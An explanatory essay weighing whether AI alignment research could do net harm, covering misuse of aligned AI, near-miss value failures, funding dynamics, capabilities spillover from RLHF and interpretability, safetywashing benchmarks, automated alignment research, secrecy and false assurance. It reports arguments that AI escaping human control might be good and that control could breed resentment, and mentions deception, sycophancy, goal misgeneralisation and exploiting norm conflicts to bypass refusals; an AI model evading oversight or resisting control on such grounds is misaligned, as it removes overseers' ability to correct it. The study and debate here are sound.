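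He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and thought it might make agents much easier to build than tools. This change matters most for backfire because, if developers will build agents in any case, a theory of safe agents is more like the 9-point reduction in the example than the 70-point increase. Karnofsky had therefore lost much of his reason for expecting harm, though he still saw some potential in tools. He had gained little evidence that MIRI's theory would help, and he didn't claim in 2016 that it would work.

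The idea that software would stay a tool now looks wrong. Early chatbots worked much as Karnofsky had imagined, answering questions and leaving people to act on the answers. Companies then turned the same language models into agents by adding software that carries out what the model writes. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, these agents were weak until recently. In mid-2024 the start-up Cognition won praise when its agent Devin scored only 15% on a test of software engineering. Agents then improved quickly, and the leading AI companies now concentrate on them. *Agents of Chaos*, by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, examines the weaknesses of agents with lasting memory, email accounts and access to files.

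Karnofsky was right that developers can separate calculating a plan from carrying it out, but they have found it worthwhile to connect the two. Companies made that choice without CORAL's theory of agents, so it would be hard to blame the theory for it. His doubt about relevance has held up better, since CORAL's proofs may not apply to agents built from language models.

### Worse than 51 to 49

Karnofsky's remark that the odds are "worse than 51/49", which Schmied quotes, comes from *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had asked whether people working on well-defined safety projects could now be 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were still closer to 51 to 49, as people used to say a decade earlier. Karnofsky was by then working at Anthropic, an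 AI company whose president is his wife.

Karnofsky's pessimistic answer was about the effect on the next several billion years. Wiblin suggested odds of 60 to 40 for effects over the next 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky accepted that those odds were more reasonable for someone with narrower aims. Wiblin also expected most of the work to make no difference in the end, so his 60% is an estimate of something close to *s*.

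Some of the harms Karnofsky had in mind are mundane, such as a researcher doing excellent work but annoying the wrong person at the wrong time. Others come from confusion about which outcomes would be good. AIs that escaped human control might turn out to be wiser and kinder than people, in which case developing techniques to keep them obedient would be a terrible mistake. A human who took over the world might also be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering deliberately.

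Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all the work on AI safety would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the odds were probably better than that, because a larger sample has less noise. Suppose there are 10,000 independent projects of equal importance, each with a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing harm. The chance that the good ones outnumber the harmful ones is about 98%.

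That reassurance depends on the projects failing for unrelated reasons. If one researcher annoys an official, the others can still do good. But if keeping humans in control is a mistake, every project that strengthens human control does harm, and funding more of them makes things worse. Unlike Casper, Karnofsky still expects the work to help slightly more than it hurts, so he evidently doesn't think this is likely enough to make harm the more probable result.

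### When alignment works for the wrong people

Karnofsky's 2012 argument assumed that attempts at alignment would fail, whereas Yum's *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (2024) assumes that they succeed. It considers a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini to build AI systems as "language agents", which store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences that a language model uses to decide what to do next. The proposal is meant to avoid mistakes like one made by an AI trained to open chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, and the AI kept hoarding them when they became plentiful. A language agent with some common sense should collect only as many keys as it needs, and people can read its plans to check.

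Yum accepts that this might make AI easier to align, but a system that reliably does what its owner wants will also do what a terrorist owner wants. He argues that easier alignment will lead more criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to build AI for destructive purposes, and that the belief that alignment has become easier could have the same effect. Governments that feel threatened might also build such systems in self-defence, which could intensify an arms race. Some of the resulting damage might be irreversible.

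To support his view that the harm would probably outweigh the benefit, Yum lists good outcomes of powerful aligned AI, such as better cancer detection and economic growth, and bad ones, such as cyberattacks, surveillance and advanced biological weapons. Kirk-Giannini replies that most of these outcomes don't depend on alignment, and that Yum should ask how much alignment changes the likelihood of each. For example, better computer vision will make both cancer detection and surveillance more effective whether or not anyone solves the alignment problem. Yum's list also leaves out a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which alignment research aims to prevent.

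The table shows why the changes matter, using invented probabilities and assuming that at most one of the two catastrophes occurs.

| Catastrophe | No alignment research | Research, with a small rise in misuse | Research, with a large rise in misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| From misalignment | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| From misuse | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Total | 12% | 9% | 14% |

Research makes misuse more likely in both cases, as Yum predicts, but it does net harm only if that rise is larger than the 6-point fall in misalignment.

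Yum does suggest that misalignment may be the smaller danger, because AI mistakes are often harmless. His examples include a virtual assistant that gave an unhelpful answer about cheese. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who fear a catastrophe are worried about much more capable systems that competently pursue the wrong goal. He is right that mistakes like the assistant's are poor evidence about such systems. But his reply shows only that Yum hasn't established net harm. It doesn't establish net benefit, because it doesn't estimate either change.

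Alignment doesn't have to mean obeying every user, and companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that current methods can't prevent misuse because they give a model only shallow habits of being helpful, honest and harmless. An attacker can exploit conflicts between these norms, for example by making a refusal seem unhelpful. A deeper method might reduce misuse as well as misalignment, which would weaken Yum's trade-off. It would do little about a hostile government that trained its own model, since that government would choose the norms.

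There is a related trade-off between losing control of AI and letting a few people control too much of it. In a November 2025 interview excerpted in *Quotes*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner says that a small number of developers would be easier to coordinate and regulate, but would give very few people control of a very powerful technology. Wiblin adds that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

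This disagreement can determine whether a project appears to help or harm on balance. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of losing control but add 1 percentage point to the risk of a disastrous seizure of power. For someone who puts the risk of losing control at 1 in 2, the measure lowers the total risk by 24 points. For someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000, the measure raises the total by 0.95 points. The same applies to alignment research if it removes a fixed share of the misalignment risk. *b* is then smaller for people who think misalignment is unlikely, so they have more reason to fear that the research does harm on balance.

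The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures could make matters worse even if nobody misuses AI. They assume that AI systems will inevitably fail, that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and that safety measures allow systems to become more powerful before they fail. For example, a system that would have failed early and killed 1,000 people might, with better safety measures, keep working until it is powerful enough to kill a million. The philosophers examine three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism, and find difficulties with each.

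Their argument also works only if the early failure prevents the later one, which depends heavily on how people respond to small disasters. If the company repairs the system after 1,000 deaths and carries on, the million may die anyway. But if an early disaster would frighten governments into stopping such projects, safety measures that postpone the disaster do harm.

### Near misses

The calculations about misuse treat every catastrophe as equally bad, but a near miss, an AI whose goals are almost right, could be worse than extinction. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has little reason to create beings that suffer, whereas an AI with goals closer to ours would probably have some concept of suffering, and a mistake could lead it to produce suffering on a vast scale. For example, a programmer might accidentally reverse a sign, so that the AI maximises what it should minimise. OpenAI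 researchers once made this mistake while training GPT-2, an early language model, which learned to write the kind of text that people had rated worst. A hostile AI might also threaten to torture people to extort concessions from an AI that cared about them.

Suppose alignment research removes a 10 in a million chance of extinction. In 8 of those 10 cases the result is a good future, and in the other 2 it is a near miss. If extinction is 1 unit worse than a good future and a near miss is *k* units worse, then:

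net benefit per million = 10 − 2*k*

The research does harm if *k*, the number of times worse a near miss is than extinction, is greater than 5. Someone who thinks nothing could be worse than extinction would set *k* at 1 or below and count the research as a clear benefit. Someone who gives great weight to extreme suffering might set *k* at 100.

This calculation assumes that, without the research, an AI would have goals unrelated to ours, like making paperclips. That may be wrong, since companies already train AI systems on human writing and reward them for pleasing people. If ordinary training tends to produce near misses, alignment research might turn some of them into good futures. Each time it did would be worth *k* units, so the argument for the research gets stronger as near misses get worse.

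Researchers can also aim for less than a full copy of human values. A system built to carry out limited tasks has fewer values to get wrong, and its developers can check specifically for reversed signs in its goals. A critic could reply that someone else may use the same findings to attempt a full copy. Whether the near-miss argument counts for or against the research therefore depends on what AI systems would be like without it and on how bad the worst futures are, and people disagree about both.

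### When the most optimistic funder decides

Even if most funders have good judgment, a harmful project can be funded if a single funder misjudges it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a helpful one, and an 80% chance of recognising a helpful project. They judge independently, and any one of them can pay for the whole project. With *n* funders, the chance that at least one supports a harmful project is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes that half of all proposals are harmful.

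| Number of funders | Harmful project gets money | Helpful project gets money | Share of funded projects that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | Almost 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | Almost 100% | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | Almost 100% | 50% |

The funders' judgment is equally good in every row. A grant is strong evidence that a project helps when there is only one funder, but almost no evidence when there are 20, because at least one of them supports almost every proposal.

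The ten funders would do much better if they voted. If a project needed six approvals, a harmful one would get funding less than 1% of the time and a helpful one about 97% of the time. Requiring all ten to agree would be a mistake, because helpful projects would then get funding only about 11% of the time.

This problem could affect CORAL's appeal for donations, since a single donor could pay for the new researcher. A donor who finds that others have declined should ask why before assuming that she has seen something they missed. If they thought the work was dangerous, their refusals are evidence about *s*. But they may have found the mathematics too hard to assess, or preferred another charity. Their judgments may also be less independent than those in the table.

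The same reasoning applies to publication. If several researchers independently discover a dangerous algorithm, the one who worries least about it may publish it, and the others' caution will have achieved little. This reasoning does not show that most alignment research is harmful. Half of the proposals in the example were harmful by assumption, and the curse explains only why so many of those were funded.

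### What critics stress in 2026

Schmied published *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* in June 2026 because he knew of no good list of these risks. Several of his entries concern politics: bad regulation could make things worse, campaigners could turn people against the cause, centralising power could help authoritarian governments, and spreading it could make misuse easier. Technical research can have such effects too, because, as Karnofsky pointed out in his interview with 80,000 Hours, what alignment researchers find will influence which policies governments consider.

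Other entries concern the AI systems themselves. If they can suffer, methods for controlling them might cause great harm. If powerful AI is best described as playing humanlike roles, trying to control it might also make it resent its "oppressors". Schmied also lists a false sense of security, declining integrity as the field becomes more mainstream, and faster AI progress, including progress by AI companies founded partly because of safety concerns.

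Karnofsky's 2012 critique was mostly about a theory that doesn't work, but several of Schmied's concerns would apply even to one that does. If CORAL found a reliable way to make AI pursue any chosen goal, a dictator could use it to stay in power, and a company could use it to control AI systems that deserved better treatment. A more rigorous proof might prevent an accident, but it wouldn't prevent these misuses.

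The list doesn't show that harm is more likely than help, and Schmied doesn't believe it is. He loosely estimates a 60% chance that the work has done good so far. He also left out several risks that he finds implausible or minor. One is that stories about AI doom in the training data might teach systems to behave badly. Another is that failed predictions of disaster might lead people to ignore later warnings. He discounts this second risk because many safety researchers no longer make confident predictions of doom.

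A commenter added a risk from computer security. Security software often has privileged access to the systems it protects, so attackers who find a flaw in it can do more damage. Software that monitors or restricts AI could create the same weakness. Another commenter asked whether the list would change much. Schmied answered that people had known about every entry, at least in principle, for several years, but that he doubted anyone had thought of them all. This gives some support to West's view that people mostly misjudge dangers they can already name, but almost any list of known risks would do the same.

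## Whether alignment research speeds up AI capabilities

Schmied lists faster AI progress as a danger, and it can happen even if nobody misuses the research or trusts it too much. This side effect of safety research, called capabilities spillover, can arise in three ways. A safety technique may make AI products more useful, which attracts customers and investment. Capability researchers may reuse an insight that safety researchers have published. And worry about AI risk may itself lead people to start, fund or join AI companies.

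### How much lost time would cancel the benefit

Suppose that an extra year of preparation before powerful AI arrives would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The figure is invented, but it makes the trade-off easy to see. A project that brings powerful AI forward by *t* years then adds 0.01*t* to the risk. If *b* is 3 in a million, the project breaks even when:

0.01 × *t* = 0.000003

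So *t* is 0.0003 years, or about 2.6 hours. If CORAL makes powerful AI arrive sooner by more than that, it does harm on balance, even if nothing else goes wrong.

The 2.6 hours is an average over all possible outcomes. CORAL will probably not change the date, but it has a small chance of changing it by months. In the earlier example, there was a 1 in 2,000 chance that a careless developer would adopt the group's algorithms, and the lost time was then fatal in 1 case in 250. If losing a year raises the risk by 1 percentage point, a 1 in 250 risk corresponds to losing about five months. A 1 in 2,000 chance of losing that much time is an average loss of 1.75 hours, two thirds of the break-even figure, just as *h* was two thirds of *b*.

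The break-even time is *b* divided by the value of a year. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Break-even speed-up |
|---|---|
| *b* is 3 in a million and a year is worth 1 point | 2.6 hours |
| A year is worth 5 points | 32 minutes |
| A year is worth 0.1 points | 26 hours |
| *b* is 30 in a million | 26 hours |
| *b* is 0.3 in a million | 16 minutes |
| The project also adds 1 in a million of risk in other ways | 1.8 hours |
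| Slower progress later gives back half of the lost time | 5.3 hours |

The value of an extra year is the hardest of these to estimate, and it depends on which year the world loses. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, because they can then study the failures they worry about. A speed-up that shortens the years before such systems exist would do much less harm than one that shortens the time between those systems and dangerous ones. He also thinks that slowing progress now could make it more abrupt later, when people realise how much they had underestimated the technology.

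MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) gives a reason to value the early years more highly. MIRI described its research as an attempt to become less confused about alignment, and argued that people must clear up some confusions before they can clear up others. If so, hiring more researchers at the end won't make up for lost years. Someone who thinks delay is harmful, perhaps because it would let a more reckless developer catch up, would give an extra year a negative value and count spillover as a benefit.

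### A technique that made AI more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of a safety technique with commercial value. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the models' outputs. They preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The additional training took less than 2% of the computing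 power used to train GPT-3.

The small InstructGPT contained no more knowledge than GPT-3, but it was much better at following people's instructions. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022.

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and still defends that work. He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have put basic solutions into practice, and that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, rely on the same methods. He also thinks the work did little to speed up capabilities, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, others would have developed RLHF eventually, and safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed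 it up. His "wild guess" is that his own work in those years accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

If losing a year adds 1 percentage point to the risk, each lost day adds about 27 in a million. Three days would add 82 in a million, so Christiano's work would have needed roughly a 1 in 12,000 chance of averting a catastrophe to offset the added risk. That chance is far higher than anyone assumed for CORAL, but it isn't absurd for a technique that so much later safety research has built on.

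A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the damage was greater, estimating that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and crediting most of its success to RLHF. The disagreement narrowed when the critic explained that total AI investment, on the same broad definition, was $200 billion to $500 billion a year. The reply was that a 2 to 5% increase might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by an estimated one to four weeks. If each year of acceleration adds 1 percentage point of risk, one to four weeks adds 190 to 770 in a million. The critic still expected ChatGPT's share of the money to hasten AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment.

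It is less clear how much of this to blame on RLHF. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained on highly rated answers and another with RLHF, and one side in the thread had seen comparisons showing only a modest difference. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two, including the training data. The critic pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that alarmed users in February 2023, as an example of what companies get without RLHF, though this relied on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. A company also has to decide to release a product. Anthropic had built a similar assistant before ChatGPT appeared and chose not to launch it.

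Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF did no good if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. The reply was that doing something sooner still matters, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. This seems right. If others would have done the same work a year later, Christiano's contribution was a year of safety benefits and a year of faster capabilities progress, and the commenter's argument doesn't show which was larger.

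Christiano's estimate may also leave out an important later development. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve math and programming problems, and automatic checks supply much of the feedback that people used to give. Nobody has measured how much the earlier work on human feedback sped this up. If it helped a great deal, Christiano's estimate of a few days is too low.

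Most alignment researchers seem willing to accept some spillover. When the software company AE Studio surveyed about a hundred of them in 2024, they generally rejected the idea that alignment and capabilities research are mutually exclusive. This is weak evidence that the trade-off is good, since people who think alignment research does more harm than good are less likely to do it.

### Insights that capability researchers reuse

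Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, about induction heads, which are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If a text has already mentioned "Vanessa Kosoy", an induction head helps the model continue the next "Vanessa" with "Kosoy".

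Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used this finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve state space models. These models can process long texts with less computation than transformers, the design behind most language models. In their tests, existing state space models did poorly on the induction task and a similar recall task, so the researchers designed a new component that could do both. A model with this component came within 0.4 points of a transformer on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A hybrid that kept two of the transformer's attention layers beat the transformer by 1 point. Gu and Dao used the induction task again in *Mamba* (2023), a widely cited successor.

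This is spillover, since safety-minded researchers published a finding and other people used it to design more efficient models. But a citation doesn't show that the designers needed the finding. The recall task came from earlier capabilities research and tests a closely related skill, so Fu, Dao and their colleagues would probably have noticed the same weakness anyway. Some spillover may also go uncited, because AI companies don't publish everything they learn from other people's work. Some recent models combine such components with attention, but nobody has estimated how much time the interpretability research saved.

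Fu, Dao and their colleagues found a single test useful without a full account of how language models work. Capability researchers may likewise need only a small part of CORAL's theory, whereas a proof of safety might require all of it.

### Companies founded out of concern about AI

Concern about AI risk helped start three of the leading AI companies. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg was already worried that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and he and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The following year, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI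 that December, with $1 billion in pledges. In 2021, a group of former OpenAI employees, including some who had led the work on GPT-3, founded Anthropic with an emphasis on safety. Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing donor to AI safety, led the company's first investment round of $124 million.

Altman tweeted in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The tweet may have been partly a joke, but Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI's founding.

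It is much harder to say what would have happened otherwise. Google had started a deep learning group in 2011 without any such motive, and its researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that the transformer had nothing to do with alignment, and neither did Alec Radford's later work at OpenAI training transformers to predict large amounts of text. But Radford did that work at a company founded partly out of fear of AI. Without OpenAI, he might have done it somewhere else, or Google might have kept its chatbots private for longer.

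If powerful AI would have arrived six months later without OpenAI, then at 1 percentage point of risk per year of earlier arrival, founding the company added half a point, or 5,000 in a million. That is more than a thousand times the *b* assumed for CORAL. A full estimate would also include the safety research OpenAI has funded and the chance that a more careless company would have led the field instead. The six months is a guess, and no one can test what would have happened without OpenAI.

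This history is a stronger argument against publicity about AI risk than against technical research. A grant for a mathematician is unlikely to lead to a new company, although it may train someone who later joins one. If the grant had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a company that brought powerful AI forward by a month, the expected loss would be about 4 minutes. At 1 in 100, the expected loss would be about 7 hours, and the project would do harm. This gives the donor another reason to find out where the group's former members work.

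### Whether safety benchmarks measure capability

Some research may count as safety work only because of its label. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, follow general capability. They combined the results of a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. The table shows some of the results. Higher benchmark scores always mean safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on that benchmark.

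| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get round refusals | −42.8% |
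| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. A company could improve its score on one of these by training a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety.

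The study compares finished models, so it can't show that safety research made any of them more capable. But a high correlation suggests that *s* may be low for work aimed at that benchmark. If larger models will solve the problem anyway, the work has less chance of averting a catastrophe. And if the easiest way to raise the score is to build a better model, researchers trying to raise it may end up doing capabilities research. Work on sycophancy looks better on both counts, since in 2024 sycophancy was getting worse as models improved.

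A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover, though. The study left out transparency research because that field had no well-established benchmarks, yet the finding about induction heads came from such research. A benchmark of this kind also couldn't assess a mathematical theory like CORAL's. Ren and colleagues are particularly critical of alignment theory because they found that intuitive arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability. The donor's reasoning about how CORAL could help or harm is also an intuitive argument, so their finding is a fair warning to her, even though the study didn't test any arguments about spillover.

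### Automated alignment research

AI systems now do some alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether AI models, which were already helping to develop their successors, could give alignment researchers a similar boost. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reported a test on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, spent about 30 minutes trying each one on a small model, and shared their results.

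The best methods reduced all ten problems, and they also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, whereas human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

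Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but they had no rule against methods that made it better. This check shows that the methods didn't make the model safer by weakening it in those three areas, but it reveals little about whether they sped up AI.

The set-up could be a larger source of spillover than the training methods. It gives agents a list of scores to improve, lets them run experiments, and keeps whatever works. Chen and colleagues have published the code, and someone could presumably replace the safety benchmarks with capability benchmarks. Leading AI companies have built their own tools for automating research, so they may gain little from the code, but a smaller developer might gain more. The agents are also cheap, at about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150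 an hour.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours improving the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the same ten problems, while the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. If alignment training becomes this quick, companies may release powerful models sooner, but they may also have time to fix problems they would otherwise have left alone.

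Automation also changes the value of preparation time. If agents can do a month's safety research in a day, losing that day means losing a month's work, so the break-even speed-up is shorter near the end of the preparation period. Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect automation to help capabilities more than alignment. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial was short, but some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. Capability researchers usually get feedback more easily, so alignment could progress more slowly even if both fields use the same tools.

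### Whether abstract theory spills over less

CORAL's mathematics is far from use in any product, which may make it less likely than RLHF to speed up capabilities. MIRI has pointed out that engineers don't use logical induction, its theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It also argues that people can build very capable AI by trial and error without understanding the underlying concepts, much as evolution produced human intelligence without a theory. If so, developers have less reason to look for a theory of agents in CORAL's papers.

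The same distance makes the theory less likely to help, because papers that nobody reads won't help anyone find a fatal flaw. Suppose CORAL's work is ten times less likely to influence anyone than in the base example. Then *b* falls to 0.3 in a million and *h* to 0.2 in a million, while *s* stays at 60%. The expected speed-up falls to about 10 minutes, but the largest speed-up the project could cause without doing more expected harm than good also falls, from 2.6 hours to 16 minutes.

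Abstractness improves the balance only if it reduces harmful uses more than helpful ones. MIRI illustrates this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result, so a programmer knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but not faster. Probability theory alone can't recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. MIRI thought it very hard to tell in advance which of the two a theory of alignment would resemble.

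How soon powerful AI arrives also matters. MIRI noted that if deep learning is already close to AGI, a new theory has little time to inspire a rival approach, so it would mostly have influence by being applied directly to deep learning systems. A short timeline therefore reduces the spillover that Kosoy's new learning algorithms might cause. But it also leaves CORAL less time to finish a theory, and makes success depend on whether its proofs can cover systems that companies train in a very different way. A donor who expects powerful AI within a few years should lower both *b* and *h*, and she can't assume that *h* will fall more than *b*.

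### What secrecy prevents and what it costs

Researchers who fear spillover can keep their results private. In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default" for most of its new work. It would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. MIRI chose this policy partly because its insights might help capability researchers. It also wanted to spend less time writing for outsiders, and its researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private.

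MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. The policy would make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism from outside scientists, and help other people working on the same problems. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. The longer MIRI held a result back, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone was to discover it independently. If someone did, the secrecy would only have delayed the spillover, and two groups would have done the same work.

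The early evidence on recruitment was mildly reassuring. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser, including the well-known programmer Edward Kmett, and gave six to eight hires by the end of 2019 as the most likely outcome. But MIRI had done some of this recruiting before it announced the policy, and nobody knows whom it would have hired otherwise. Its leaders later concluded that the research had largely failed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether secrecy contributed to the failure, because they haven't seen most of the work.

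An earlier example assumed that keeping CORAL's algorithms private lowers *h* without changing *b*. That assumption is too generous if the group also withholds results that a company would need to find a flaw. Suppose full secrecy removes 90% of the harm in the base example. The table shows how the result depends on how much of the benefit remains.

| Policy | *b* (per million) | *h* (per million) | Net expected lives |
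|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 3 | 2 | 8,000 |
| Secrecy, half the benefit survives | 1.5 | 0.2 | 10,400 |
| Secrecy, 40% survives | 1.2 | 0.2 | 8,000 |
| Secrecy, a fifth survives | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3,200 |

Secrecy is better than full publication here only if it preserves more than 40% of the benefit. That might be realistic if the group has a trusted contact at each leading company and can show them the relevant proofs. It is less realistic for a group that nobody consults, whose best chance of helping may be that a stranger reads a paper and recognises a problem.

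CORAL can decide separately whether to publish each result. A theorem about when a class of agents becomes unsafe may be useful mainly to people trying to avoid building such agents, much like interval arithmetic, whereas an efficient learning algorithm is useful to anyone. The group could publish the theorem at once and hold back the algorithm until outside reviewers had assessed it confidentially. That would preserve much of the criticism and recruitment that MIRI expected to lose, although a capable reader can work out even from a theorem which algorithm to look for.

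## Whether safety research creates false assurance

A method that makes a system safer can still make a catastrophe more likely if a company trusts a proof too much. Secrecy does little to prevent this false assurance, because a research group can keep its algorithms private but must share its proofs for anyone to benefit from them.

### How a safer system can lead to a worse decision

Suppose a developer releases a system only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is below 5%. Without a new safety method, the risk is 8%, the developer knows this, and it waits. With the method, the actual risk is 6%, but the developer believes it is 4% and releases the system. The system is safer than before, but people now face a 6% risk from a system that would otherwise not have been released.

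The same method can help a different developer. The table assumes that waiting carries no risk.

| Developer | Without the method | With the method | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, trusts the method too much | Believes 8%, waits | Believes 4%, releases at 6% | +6 points |
| Cautious, judges the method correctly | Believes 8%, waits | Believes 6%, waits | None |
| Reckless, accepts a risk of up to 10% | Releases at 8% | Releases at 6% | −2 points |
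| Cautious but overconfident, until the method reveals the danger | Believes 3%, releases at 8% | Believes 6%, waits | −8 points |

In practice, waiting can also be risky. If the developer would have released an improved version a year later at a risk of 3%, the method adds 3 percentage points of risk instead of 6. If a rival would have used the delay to release a system with an 8% risk, and the early release prevents that, the method lowers the risk by 2 points.

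A donor to CORAL can use the table to see how much the research's value depends on which companies rely on its proofs. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a company building dangerous AI comes to rely on one. A reckless company would have released its system anyway, so the proof removes 2 percentage points of risk. A cautious company would have waited, so if it trusts the proof too much, the proof adds 6 points. If four in five such companies are reckless and the rest are cautious but too trusting, *b* from this route is 1.6 in a million, *h* is 1.2 in a million and *s* is 57%. The research looks worse as the share of cautious companies rises, and *b* and *h* are equal when that share reaches one in four.

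Developers may overrate a method because they judge risk by the failures they can see. Fixing every visible fault makes a system seem much safer, even if the faults that could cause a catastrophe appear only later. Safety scores can also mislead. Ren and colleagues found that many of them largely track general capability. Nobody can check a developer's estimate of a method's benefit against a known figure because, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the rate of catastrophes.

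### Spending a safety gain on speed

A developer can also offset a safety gain without misjudging the risk. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk, and its current system poses that risk. A new method halves the risk of any given system. Knowing this, the developer builds a more powerful system, which brings the risk back to 5%. Economists call this risk compensation. Better measurement wouldn't prevent it, as it would have for the developer that confused 6% with 4%, because this developer already knows the risk.

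If developers compensate fully, the research has no effect on the risk. Full compensation therefore lowers *b* without adding to *h*. The research does harm this way only if developers end up taking more risk than they did before.

The best-known evidence on risk compensation comes from seat belts. *On the Road Again*, a paper on traffic deaths and car insurance, traces the theory to a 1975 article by Sam Peltzman. He argued that drivers seek a certain level of risk, so they drive more aggressively when their cars become safer. The paper also cites a 2001 study of Canada's seat-belt laws, which found that deaths fell by less than predicted because drivers offset some of the gain.

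One way to test the theory is to count deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car. Seat belts don't protect these people, so more of them should die if belts make drivers reckless. *Risk compensation or risk reduction?* (2007) reports that in American states, people both inside and outside cars were safer after belt use rose. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, also found that belts saved lives in the United States, with no significant support for the theory. Their estimate of the lives saved was well below the figure the national road safety agency used, but the agency may simply have been too optimistic.

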